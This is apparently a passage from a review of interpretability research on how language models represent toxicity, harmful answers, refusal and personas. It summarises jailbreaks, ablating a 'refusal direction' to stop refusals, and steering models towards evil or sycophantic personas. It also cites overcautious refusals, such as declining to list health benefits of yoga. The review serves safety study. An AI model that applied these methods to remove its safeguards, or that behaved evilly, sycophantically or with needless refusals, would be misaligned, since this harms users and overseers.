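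Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the response is positive or negative. Patching all four groups matches or nearly matches DPO, and sometimes beats it. The result is not very specific, because in Llama the four groups contain 239,460 neurons, about half of those in the model's feed-forward blocks, and leave out exactly those that became more toxic. A second experiment is more convincing because it uses nothing from the DPO-trained model. The team changed the responses of 55% of neurons by only 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, but its continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well.

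These results show that a few neurons don't explain DPO's effect, but DPO may still work by bypassing the components that produce toxic text rather than removing them. The value vectors barely changed in any of the four models, so those components are still present after training.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked in *GloSS over Toxicity* whether toxic neurons are necessary for toxic output. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying these neurons tenfold made toxicity rise quickly, but suppressing them lowered it by less than 0.08. A later version of the work, *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the 500 most toxic neurons reduced toxicity by 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The neurons correlate with toxicity and can increase it, but the models hardly need them to produce toxic output.

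Duan and colleagues think that the remaining neurons rebuild the missing output. Suppose the toxicity direction is (1, 0). Neurons that write (1, 3) and (1, −3) each point mostly in other directions, so neither would appear on a list of toxic neurons, but together they write (2, 0), which lies entirely along the toxicity direction. A neuron that favours harmless words can also add to toxicity when its activation is negative, because that reverses its effect.

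If so, detoxifying a model means removing a set of directions, regardless of which neurons write to them. The team's method, GloSS, finds the main directions in which feed-forward outputs differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences. It keeps the directions whose most strongly promoted words appear on a list of bad words, then projects them out of the weights of every feed-forward block. The team reports lower toxicity than with earlier methods across six models.

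Their claim that all layers share these directions has weaker support. They added 100 times a middle-layer direction to average activations from the first and last layers, and the highest-scoring words at those layers became swear words. But word scores are computed by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so adding a large enough multiple of a swear-word direction will produce swear words at any layer, even one that never uses that direction.

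### Different locations in different models

*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) measured how much the activations of each attention and feed-forward block differ between toxic and neutral text in five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each block, it took the difference between the mean activations on 2,500 toxic texts and on 2,500 neutral ones, then added up the absolute values of the components. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the largest differences were in the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to 5. In Gemma-2-2b-it, both kinds of block differed in the early layers, but the later differences were mostly in the attention blocks. Phi-2 resembled Gemma in its early layers, but its later differences were mostly in the feed-forward blocks.

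The contrast between Qwen and Gemma may come partly from the datasets used. The detailed results for Qwen come from ParaDetox's matched pairs, while those for Gemma and Phi-2 come from RealToxicityPrompts, where toxic and neutral prompts can also differ in topic. The score also doesn't adjust for the size of a block's activations, so a block with large activations can rank highly for that reason alone.

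A second method measures how strongly the certainty of the model's next-word prediction depends on each block, and selects the blocks where this dependence is greater for toxic texts. It selected layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the first seven layers in TinyLlama, for both attention and feed-forward blocks. The paper's general claim that toxicity is found disproportionately in early feed-forward layers therefore fits Qwen better than Llama or Gemma.

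Beniwal and Singh then edited the weights of the selected blocks to cancel the difference between toxic and neutral activations. Editing feed-forward blocks reduced the share of outputs that PolyGuard, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama, while editing attention blocks increased it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. In Gemma, where the activation differences had pointed to attention, editing five feed-forward blocks still lowered the flagged share from 28.2% to 24.8%.

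PolyGuard and another classifier, Llama Guard, gave conflicting results on the same outputs. PolyGuard rated 25 to 40 percentage points more of them unsafe, while the attention edits were an improvement by Llama Guard's ratings. The researchers suspect that editing attention makes models refuse more often and that only PolyGuard penalises refusals, but they had no human ratings to check the classifiers against.

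Toxicity scores need to be paired with a check on fluency. In Llama, the study's most aggressive edit cut the share of outputs that PolyGuard classified as unsafe from 39.8% to zero, but perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297. The model was producing gibberish, which neither classifier counted as unsafe.

### Weights that support harmful answers

Harmful answers do not have to contain toxic wording, so the parts of a model that produce them may differ from those that produce insults. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (April 2026) looked for the weights that let a model answer harmful requests once its refusals have failed. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

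The team jailbroke each model and collected its answers to harmful requests. The loss L for an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to give it. For each weight W, they multiplied the weight by the slope of the loss:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. If W is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, then I is −0.1, so zeroing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The team averaged these scores over all the answers and selected the weights with the most negative averages. They discarded any that also mattered for harmless instructions and set the remaining selected weights to zero.

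This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama. On new harmful requests, scores for compliance and usable detail fell sharply in all three models under a range of jailbreaks. The altered models went back to refusing even when the researchers wrote the opening of a compliant answer for them. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

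Several controls suggest that the weights the method found have a specific role. Zeroing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect. The method also could not isolate factual knowledge in the same way, so it does not isolate every behaviour it targets.

Changing weights found using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers excluded requests that belonged to both the training and test categories. For example, when testing on privacy, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other and hardly at all with a set for answering trivia questions.

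The pruned models mostly kept their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, but got worse at following instructions. They also refused more harmless requests, including questions about financial advice. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, although they sometimes refused to do so unless given the start of the answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so much of the knowledge behind them must have survived. Pruning the same weights did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. That effect depended on a different small set of weights.

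Orgad and colleagues found that the ability to give harmful answers was harder to separate from other abilities in models without safety training. In earlier versions of OLMo-3-7B, the separation depended on refusal and vanished when the team disabled it. From the DPO stage onwards, the separation remained even with refusal disabled. Safety training may therefore do more than add refusals to an otherwise unchanged model, though the team acknowledges that its effect is hard to distinguish from that of further training in general.

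The paper describes these weights as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, since a model that keeps only these weights collapses. The "distinct mechanism" in the title is thus a small but essential part of a larger mechanism, most of which the model also uses for ordinary writing.

### Attention heads that carry a persona

Persona style seems to depend more on attention. In *Steering at the Source* (March 2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). They brought out or suppressed each persona with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. They averaged activations over the replies in each condition, then calculated the difference between the two averages in the residual stream and at the output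 of every attention and feed-forward block.

The persona's direction in the residual stream drifted gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention block (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed almost constant. To find which heads caused the turn, the team calculated a difference of means for each head's output and took its dot product with the difference for the whole attention block. A high dot product means the head supplies much of what the block writes about the persona. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six personas.

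In Qwen, the researchers then used prompts that bring out a persona and set the output of high-scoring heads to zero, starting in layer 20 and continuing in layers 15 and 19. This sharply lowered the trait scores a judge model gave the replies, while removing random heads did not. The replies stayed coherent and general knowledge was unaffected. Because the experiment also removed heads outside layer 20, it is better evidence for a small group of heads than for exactly three.

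The role of these heads is less certain. An instruction in the system prompt can reach the tokens of the reply only through attention, so removing the heads may just stop the model from acting on the instruction to play a character. In that case, the heads might matter much less for a persona that fine-tuning has built into the weights. Adding the persona's direction at these heads brought out the trait even with a neutral system prompt, which is evidence against this explanation, although this kind of steering is limited evidence of what a model normally does.

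The pattern was also less clear in two larger models, gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, where Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers. They suggest that larger models spread the function more widely, but these two models also differ from the others in design, which could explain the result instead.

### Why the locations disagree

Three of these studies used a version of Llama-3.1-8B. One found the relevant parts in half the feed-forward neurons, another in a tiny fraction of the weights, and the third in three attention heads. These findings are compatible because the studies examined different behaviours. Choosing a swear word, writing out dangerous instructions and keeping up a tone of voice need not involve the same computation.

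The results of removing components are harder to reconcile. Duan and colleagues switched off 500 of GPT-2's 98,304 feed-forward neurons and barely reduced toxicity, while Orgad and colleagues zeroed at most one weight in 100,000 in much larger models and greatly reduced harmful answers. The difference is probably due in part to how the researchers chose what to remove. Duan and colleagues chose neurons that resembled a probe's direction, but Palit and colleagues traced a toxicity probe and found that much of what it detects has no effect on the next word. Orgad and colleagues chose weights by their estimated effect on the harmful answer. Training may matter too, since GPT-2 had no safety training and harmful answers are harder to isolate in such models. Applying both selection methods to the same model and behaviour would help separate these explanations.

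Redundancy can also hide a component's role. If two heads have the same effect, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together. Comparing average activations picks out too many components, because it includes blocks that respond to a toxic prompt without helping to produce toxic output.

Even a perfect method might not trace toxic output to a single location. An attention head could carry information about an insult from the prompt to the end of the text, where a feed-forward neuron turns it into a swear word. Suppressing either one would make the output less toxic, so two studies could correctly trace the toxicity to different places, one to attention and the other to the feed-forward layers.

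## Telling a harmful request apart from the decision to refuse it

When a chat model declines to help someone forge a prescription, its activations probably contain one pattern that represents the request as harmful and another that makes the opening words of a refusal likely. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so the two patterns usually appear together and are easy to mistake for one. If they are separate, a model can answer a request that its activations represent as harmful, or refuse one that they represent as harmless.

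### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. A chat model receives an instruction inside a template, whose markers show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. For each marker after the instruction, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets at every layer. They then used a second set of prompts to choose the direction that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, with little other effect.

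Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. Ablating the direction made refusals much rarer and unsafe replies more common, while scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed for most models. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

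The researchers named this the refusal direction after its effect on the model's behavior, but acknowledged that it might instead represent "harm" or "danger". The yoga reply is compatible with both interpretations. Adding the direction may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then justified with a plausible reason.

The method Arditi and colleagues used to find the direction can't show whether it represents harmfulness or refusal, because their two sets of prompts differed in both. Choosing the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal doesn't help either, because if a harm signal causes a refusal signal, strengthening either one produces refusals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) both follow Arditi and colleagues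 in subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, but the first calls the result a refusal direction and the second calls it a harmfulness direction.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues built directions in Gemma-2-9B-it for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Typical pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular, yet adding any of the directions made the model refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. A direction can therefore cause refusals without representing harm. Ablating the direction for safety refusals left roughly 30 to 50% of non-safety refusals in place, so a single direction doesn't account for all refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families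 of directions, each able to control refusal.

Separate directions would also explain an apparent conflict between two findings. Zou and colleagues found that their harmfulness direction still classified instructions accurately when a string of near-nonsense led Vicuna-13B to comply. Arditi and colleagues found that in Qwen 1.8B Chat, such a string made activations about as similar to the refusal direction as they are for harmless instructions, which is less than is normal for harmful ones. The strings may have suppressed a refusal signal and left a harm signal in place, though the Qwen result comes from one string in one small model.

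### Harm at one token, refusal at a later one

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different tokens in Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template, just before the model's reply. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction. The team had noticed that refusals depend partly on the template's closing markers, which suggested that a refusal may not form until the model has processed them.

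The informative cases are harmful instructions that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At each layer, the team averaged the activations of refused harmful instructions and, separately, those of answered harmless ones. They then compared the activation h of each mismatched instruction with the two averages:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.5, the score is 0.2, and a positive score means the instruction is closer to the refused harmful group. A harmful instruction that the model answers should score above zero if activations track harm, and below zero if they track refusal.

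At the last instruction token, the mismatched instructions mostly grouped by harmfulness in all three models. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused, from early layers onwards in Llama3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama2. The team also tested neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mismatched instruction grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last instruction token. One weakness is that many mismatched instructions came from different datasets than the prompts used to compute the averages, so unusual wording may have influenced the scores. For instance, the refused harmless prompts came from a set deliberately written to include words such as "strangle".

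The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for refused and answered instructions at the last template token. The harmful instructions used for each were mainly ones that the models refused, so both directions mostly compare the same kinds of prompt and differ mainly in token position. In Llama2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 0.57 for activations of new refused instructions and −0.14 for those of answered ones.

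Reading harm at the last token of an instruction can mislead, because that token may be a full stop, a question mark or an ordinary word. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built a harm direction at this position and found that the last token explained the projections onto it in 71 of 75 training runs. If the harmful instructions in a dataset end in a full stop less often than the harmless ones, a difference of means will partly measure punctuation. Steering is a better test, because there is no obvious reason why a punctuation direction would change a model's answers to questions about harm.

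### Steering that separates the two

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless instructions. Llama3 refused up to 94% of them when the harmfulness direction was added at layer 9, and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added at layer 11. In Llama2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models base refusals on the harm signal, but that this signal is sometimes not enough by itself.

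Both directions can produce refusals, so the team designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". They counted "No" as the refusal word.

The normal answer for a harmless instruction is "No". In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction switched answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction switched answers from "Certainly" to "No", and subtracting the refusal direction did not. The results were similar with other wordings of the question and in Llama3. The team had to adapt the wording to each model because these small models sometimes answered the original instruction instead of the question.

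The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because the same direction produced refusals when the model was responding to an instruction and "Certainly" when it was answering a question about harm. A direction that only promoted certain words would be unlikely to do both.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. If the refusal direction makes the word "No" more likely, it could also strengthen the model's representation of the instruction as harmful without visibly changing the answer. The comparison is also uneven, because the team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing markers. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when added to the instruction's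 tokens alone. That weak effect fits the idea that refusal forms late in the prompt, but a cleaner test would add both directions to the same tokens.

### How often the two signals disagree

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm reading into a classifier called Latent Guard. It averages the score s at the last instruction token over all layers and labels an instruction harmful if the result is positive. They computed the averages used in s from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table shows how often the classifier correctly labeled instructions that the model itself had handled wrongly.

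| Model | Answered harmful instructions read as harmful | Refused harmless instructions read as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat-7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama3-Instruct-8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

Mistaken refusals fit the team's account well, since most of these prompts read as harmless even though the model refused them. The results for mistaken compliance vary much more by model. In Llama2, almost every harmful instruction it answered still read as harmful. In Qwen2, only a little over half did, so it may often have complied because it failed to recognise the harm. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold of zero may also be a poor choice for some models.

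Llama2's high figure may partly reflect a tendency to classify too many messages as harmful. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real user messages, its reading correctly classified 72.7% of the unsafe messages but only 35.3% of the safe ones. The readings from Llama3 and Qwen2 correctly classified more than 80% of the safe messages but only about a third of the unsafe ones.

### Many kinds of harm, one main direction

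Refusals tend to look alike whatever the request, while harms differ, so harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. Zhao and colleagues built separate directions for several categories in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. When the researchers subtracted this harmfulness direction, the model answered "No" when asked whether instructions from that category were harmful, in 100% of cases at the best layer. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning instead had this effect in only 32% of cases, but subtracting the one for adult content also had it in 100%.

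Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, divided harm more finely, into 55 categories such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They trained a linear probe for each category on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data. The team then asked how many independent directions the 55 sets of weights contain.

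They used singular value decomposition, which finds the main axes of a set of vectors and how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. The effective rank is the smallest number of axes that together hold a chosen share of that total, such as 95%. A set of vectors is low-rank if a few axes are enough to reach that share.

Suppose the probes for fraud, weapons and hate have the weights (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0). They span a plane, so their exact rank is 2. But the first coordinate accounts for 300 of the total squared length of 302, or 99.3%, so their effective rank at 95% is 1. All three probes point in almost the same direction and respond mainly to a shared harm signal.

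The categories can still be distinct. Suppose a fraud request has the activation (2, 3), a weapons request has (2, −3) and a harmless request has (−2, 0). The first number separates both harmful requests from the harmless one. Subtracting the weapons probe from the fraud probe gives (0, 2), which scores the fraud request 6 and the weapons request −6. The second number is therefore enough to tell fraud from weapons, even though that coordinate contributes less than 1% of the probes' squared length.

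At the 95% level, the 55 probes for Llama had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. The probes for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were low-rank only at a less demanding threshold. The probes clearly share one dominant direction, but it is less clear what that direction represents. Every probe compared its harmful prompts with ten ordinary instructions, apparently the same ten each time. Anything unusual about those ten, such as their topics or phrasing, would appear in all 55 probes and look like a common harm signal. When the researchers tested the probes together on unfamiliar harmful requests and school mathematics problems, accuracy averaged over layers fell to 65%. Words with the highest harm scores included "Halifax", "say" and "the".

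The study also does not establish that the model distinguishes the 55 categories. Each probe learned to separate one kind of harm from harmless text, which does not require capturing how that kind differs from the others. When the researchers clustered the probes' weights, the clusters matched the dataset's broader categories no better than chance.

Zhao and colleagues' steering results are better evidence of distinct categories, but the two studies' results differ on how distinct the categories are. If 55 directions had equal length and every pair had a cosine similarity of c, the main axis would account for a share of (1 + 54c)/55. A share of 95% requires c to be about 0.95, while the 0.6 that Zhao and colleagues measured for hate, harassment and violence would give 61%. Zhao and colleagues used different activations and a different method, which may explain the discrepancy.

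One direction also doesn't contain all the information about harm. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, and accuracy was still about 87%. Removing all 55 directions at five of Llama's layers only raised the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 89% to 91%. Steering along the main axis had a larger effect, but the ablation gives little reason to think the model normally depends on these directions.

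### What the model infers about the user

The earlier paper *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) had already found traces of harmful answers behind safe replies. The team gave Llama 2 13B chat harmful requests in deliberately indirect wording, and a second model judged that 39% of the replies started to answer or showed willingness to. The team then generated the start of the reply from the activations of an earlier layer, skipping the layers above it. For 56% of the requests, at least one layer after layer 13 led to an answer.

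The team concluded that harmful content can remain in earlier layers even when the model's output is safe, and that different layers prevent different harmful answers. The best single layer led to answers only about 40% of the time, barely above the normal rate, so most of the increase comes from combining a dozen or so attempts per request.

The same study examined user personas, meaning the kind of person the model's activations imply it is talking to, rather than a character the model adopts. To build a vector for a trait such as selfishness, the researchers wrote roughly 100 yes-or-no questions about it in the user's voice. They ran each question twice, with the answer fixed first as yes and then as no, and averaged the differences between the activations at the answer. They built a refusal vector from similar questions about declining to respond.

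At layer 13, the vectors for selfish, power-seeking and unlawful users had cosine similarities of 0.88, 0.76 and 0.74 with the refusal vector, compared with a mean of 0.59 across personas. Steering with these vectors also tended to have the largest effects on how often the model answered, and the model refused more often when steered towards an antisocial user. A user persona vector's similarity to the refusal vector therefore gave some indication of its effect on refusal.

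The researchers found this pattern in a small set of personas and didn't use it to predict the effects of new ones. Part of the similarity may also come from the shared question format, since even the vectors for refusing and fulfilling requests, which should be opposites, were very similar in the early layers. The refusal vector affected refusals less than several of the persona vectors did, so it may not represent refusal very well.

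A further experiment suggests that a user persona may affect refusals by changing how harmful a request seems. The researchers had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives, using activations steered towards or away from selfishness. Steering away from selfishness made the word "good" more likely relative to "bad".

### When harm registers but no refusal follows

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it without refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these failures, which need different remedies. A model that no longer recognizes harm needs more or better safety data, while one that recognizes harm but still answers needs a repair to the link between recognition and refusal. The paper also describes an attempt to tell the two apart with a probe, but withdraws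 the result because it didn't meet the paper's standard of evidence.

Zhao and colleagues found signs of both failures among jailbroken requests. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading while the harm reading often stayed high. Others sometimes made the request read as harmless. When the researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions, the models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harm reading for those instructions hardly changed.

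The gap between detecting harm and refusing may also explain why models refuse less reliably in some languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages, and found a harm signal in its middle layers that the languages share. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal comes mostly in later layers and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction. A model could therefore detect harm in every language but refuse more reliably in some than in others. However, the harm signal was noticeably stronger in English, so detection was uneven too.

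*HARC* (2026) found that the similarity between the two directions also varies from layer to layer, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers. An average over a whole model, like the 0.1 for Llama2, can hide this variation.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested which information refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Using 42 pairs of matched requests, he copied part of the activation from one request into the other and measured how much of the response carried over. He first copied a single harm direction, then added more information about right and wrong. Copying more shifted the model's moral judgements further, but the effect on refusal stayed at the level reached with the harm direction alone.

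Refusal in OLMo seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the model's other moral information. But about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral information, so other features of a request must matter too. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depended on broader moral content, while the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive.

Snapshots from OLMo's training show that the two abilities arise at different times. The directions for moral content were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor at that stage, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its final version. Later training therefore built most of the refusal mechanism on moral information the model already had.

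## Extracting a direction for one persona trait

Researchers can look for a harm direction by running a model on requests that other people wrote. But a persona is a disposition in the model's own replies, so the model has to produce the contrasting examples itself. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an automated way to obtain these examples. Their method takes a written description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and produces a difference-of-means direction called a persona vector.

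### From a written description to a vector

The method starts from only a trait's name and a short definition, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on training chat models. A capable language model uses the definition to write pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. For example, Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, bring out sycophancy by telling the model to agree with people "even if you have to compromise factual accuracy", and suppress it by asking for candour. In *PERSONA* (2026), the same automated step also produces the questions for the model to answer and the rubric for scoring its replies.

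The model under study then answers each question under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine 20 questions with five versions of each kind of instruction, which gives 100 prompts per kind.

Models don't always follow these instructions, so a judge model scores every reply for the trait and for coherence. Both teams use a cutoff of 50 out of 100 on each score. Without this filter, if a model refused to play an evil character, its refusals would fill the "evil" set and the resulting vector would point towards refusal.

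For each remaining reply, the researchers average the activations over its tokens at each layer. *SYNC* (2026) explains that they do this because the whole response carries a persona, rather than any single token. They then average over all the replies on each side and subtract one side's average from the other. In the toy case below, the first number in an activation tracks evil and the second tracks the topic.

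| Question about | Evil reply | Kind reply |
|---|---|---|
| Money | (4, 6) | (1, 6) |
| Friendship | (3, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Average | (3.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) |

The difference is (3, 0). The topic cancels out because both sets of replies answer the same questions. If the filter removes the evil reply about friendship but leaves the kind one, the difference becomes (4, 6) − (0.5, 4) = (3.5, 2), and the vector points partly towards money. Dropping both replies to that question restores (3, 0).

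Subtracting one reply to a prompt from another leaves any difference that consistently accompanies the persona trait. Evil replies, for example, may also be shorter, angrier or more violent than kind ones. The claim in *SYNC* that the two replies differ only in how they express the persona, so that subtraction leaves the persona direction, is therefore too optimistic.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a variant that keeps the reply's wording the same. The model writes a reply under a neutral system prompt. The researchers then feed that reply back to it twice, once after an instruction that calls for the trait and once after the opposite instruction, and take the difference between the average activations. This difference can't come from what the reply says, but it can come from the wording or length of the instructions. It also doesn't show that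 the model would follow either instruction.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* builds some vectors from the first token of the reply and others from the average over the reply's tokens. It also builds separate vectors for a model instructed to show a trait and a model responding to a user who shows it.

The procedure produces a vector at every layer. Researchers may choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect, as Lambert describes, or use a fixed layer near the middle of the model, as Wu and Henriksson do. Researchers test the vector by steering with it while the model answers new questions without any persona instruction, and a judge scores the replies. In Lambert's typical progression for evil, the advice is slightly less ethical at a coefficient of 0.5, the model suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm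 at 2.5. According to Lambert, nobody has established how large the coefficient can usefully be, and very large values may weaken the effect.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

In May 2026, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this method to find out when a model acquires its persona directions. They studied 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into pretraining, and looked for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

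A model trained only to predict text doesn't reliably follow a system prompt, so the team adapted the instructions. They described a character called Alex as malicious or kind, then had the model continue an unfinished sentence about him, such as one in which he finds his neighbour's wallet. The resulting vector comes from text about a third person, so it isn't obvious that it should relate to how a chat model speaks as itself.

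The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. Earlier snapshots couldn't write coherent text that showed the traits, so no examples remained after filtering to build a vector from. The representations may therefore have formed before anyone could extract them. Even snapshots that rarely produced usable examples could yield vectors that steered as strongly as those from later snapshots. The evil vector had close to its full steering effect almost from the start, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

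These early vectors may represent something fairly crude. Using a snapshot from 21 billion tokens into training, the team steered the model towards evil and asked it to continue a sentence about how Alex deals with business competitors. It wrote that he had to kill them and described him "killing and maiming". The judge gave this 89.5 for evil, but steering towards violent fiction could have produced the same score.

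The team also compared each vector with the one for the same trait at the end of pretraining. The cosine similarity started at about 0.3 and rose steadily. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine near 0, so 0.3 is a real resemblance. However, only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. The early vectors could still steer OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the finished chat model, and later ones had a larger effect.

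The early vector may make replies more evil because it partly matches the final direction. The team steered the chat model towards evil by adding a vector 0.55 times as long as an average activation. At a cosine of 0.3, this moves the activation along the final direction by about 0.17 times the length of an average activation. The rest of the early vector may also make replies more evil, through a different mechanism. Removing the final direction from the early vector and steering with the remainder would help distinguish the two explanations.

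Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that later training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. Their results support the first claim better than the second. A direction learned from stories about Alex still changes how the chat model answers a user, so later training did not erase it. But later training could also have added new directions, which the experiment wasn't designed to find.

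OLMo's later training has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, weakened only the impolite trait, which makes sense if the examples are polite. Evil and sycophancy fell at the next stage, direct preference optimisation. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made little further difference.

Steering towards evil had a larger effect after supervised fine-tuning than before it. The team attributes this to easier extraction from a model that follows instructions. But the effect also rose when the vectors came from pretraining snapshots, which easier extraction can't explain. The change in test format may be responsible, since the chat models answered questions directly while the earlier snapshots continued sentences about Alex.

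Two controls tested whether steering with any vector of the same size would change trait scores as much. One used random directions, and the other used the same replies as the real vector but flipped each reply's label with a probability of one half before subtracting the averages. The real vectors changed trait scores three to ten times as much as either control, across four traits and five snapshots. Steering with the real sycophancy vector raised the score by as much as 42.5 points, while the controls usually lowered it.

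These controls rule out general disturbance as the cause, but they don't show that a vector is specific to its trait. The evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during training, and the team suspects the two representations are intertwined. Steering with the impolite vector and scoring the replies for evil would show how much of the effect comes from general hostility.

The team repeated the study on 15 snapshots of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest snapshot is from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, too late to test the 0.22% figure. Vectors already worked at that point, and early ones generally still steered the finished chat model. However, evil vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model, so the finding that early vectors persist largely failed to replicate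 for the most safety-relevant trait. Part of the reason may be that the team steered less strongly for evil, with a coefficient of 0.3, than for sycophancy (0.5) or impoliteness (0.7).

### How much depends on the prompts and the judge

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether the kind of text used to build an evil vector matters. They built three vectors for the final pretraining snapshot of OLMo-3-7B, one from descriptions of Alex, one from conversations in which he takes part, and one from short stories. Mainstream chat models refused to write the evil stories, so the team drafted them with an uncensored open model and edited them by hand. They tested every vector on all three kinds of text. The table shows how many points steering added to the evil score, which was below 2 without steering.

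| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on conversations | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Conversations | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

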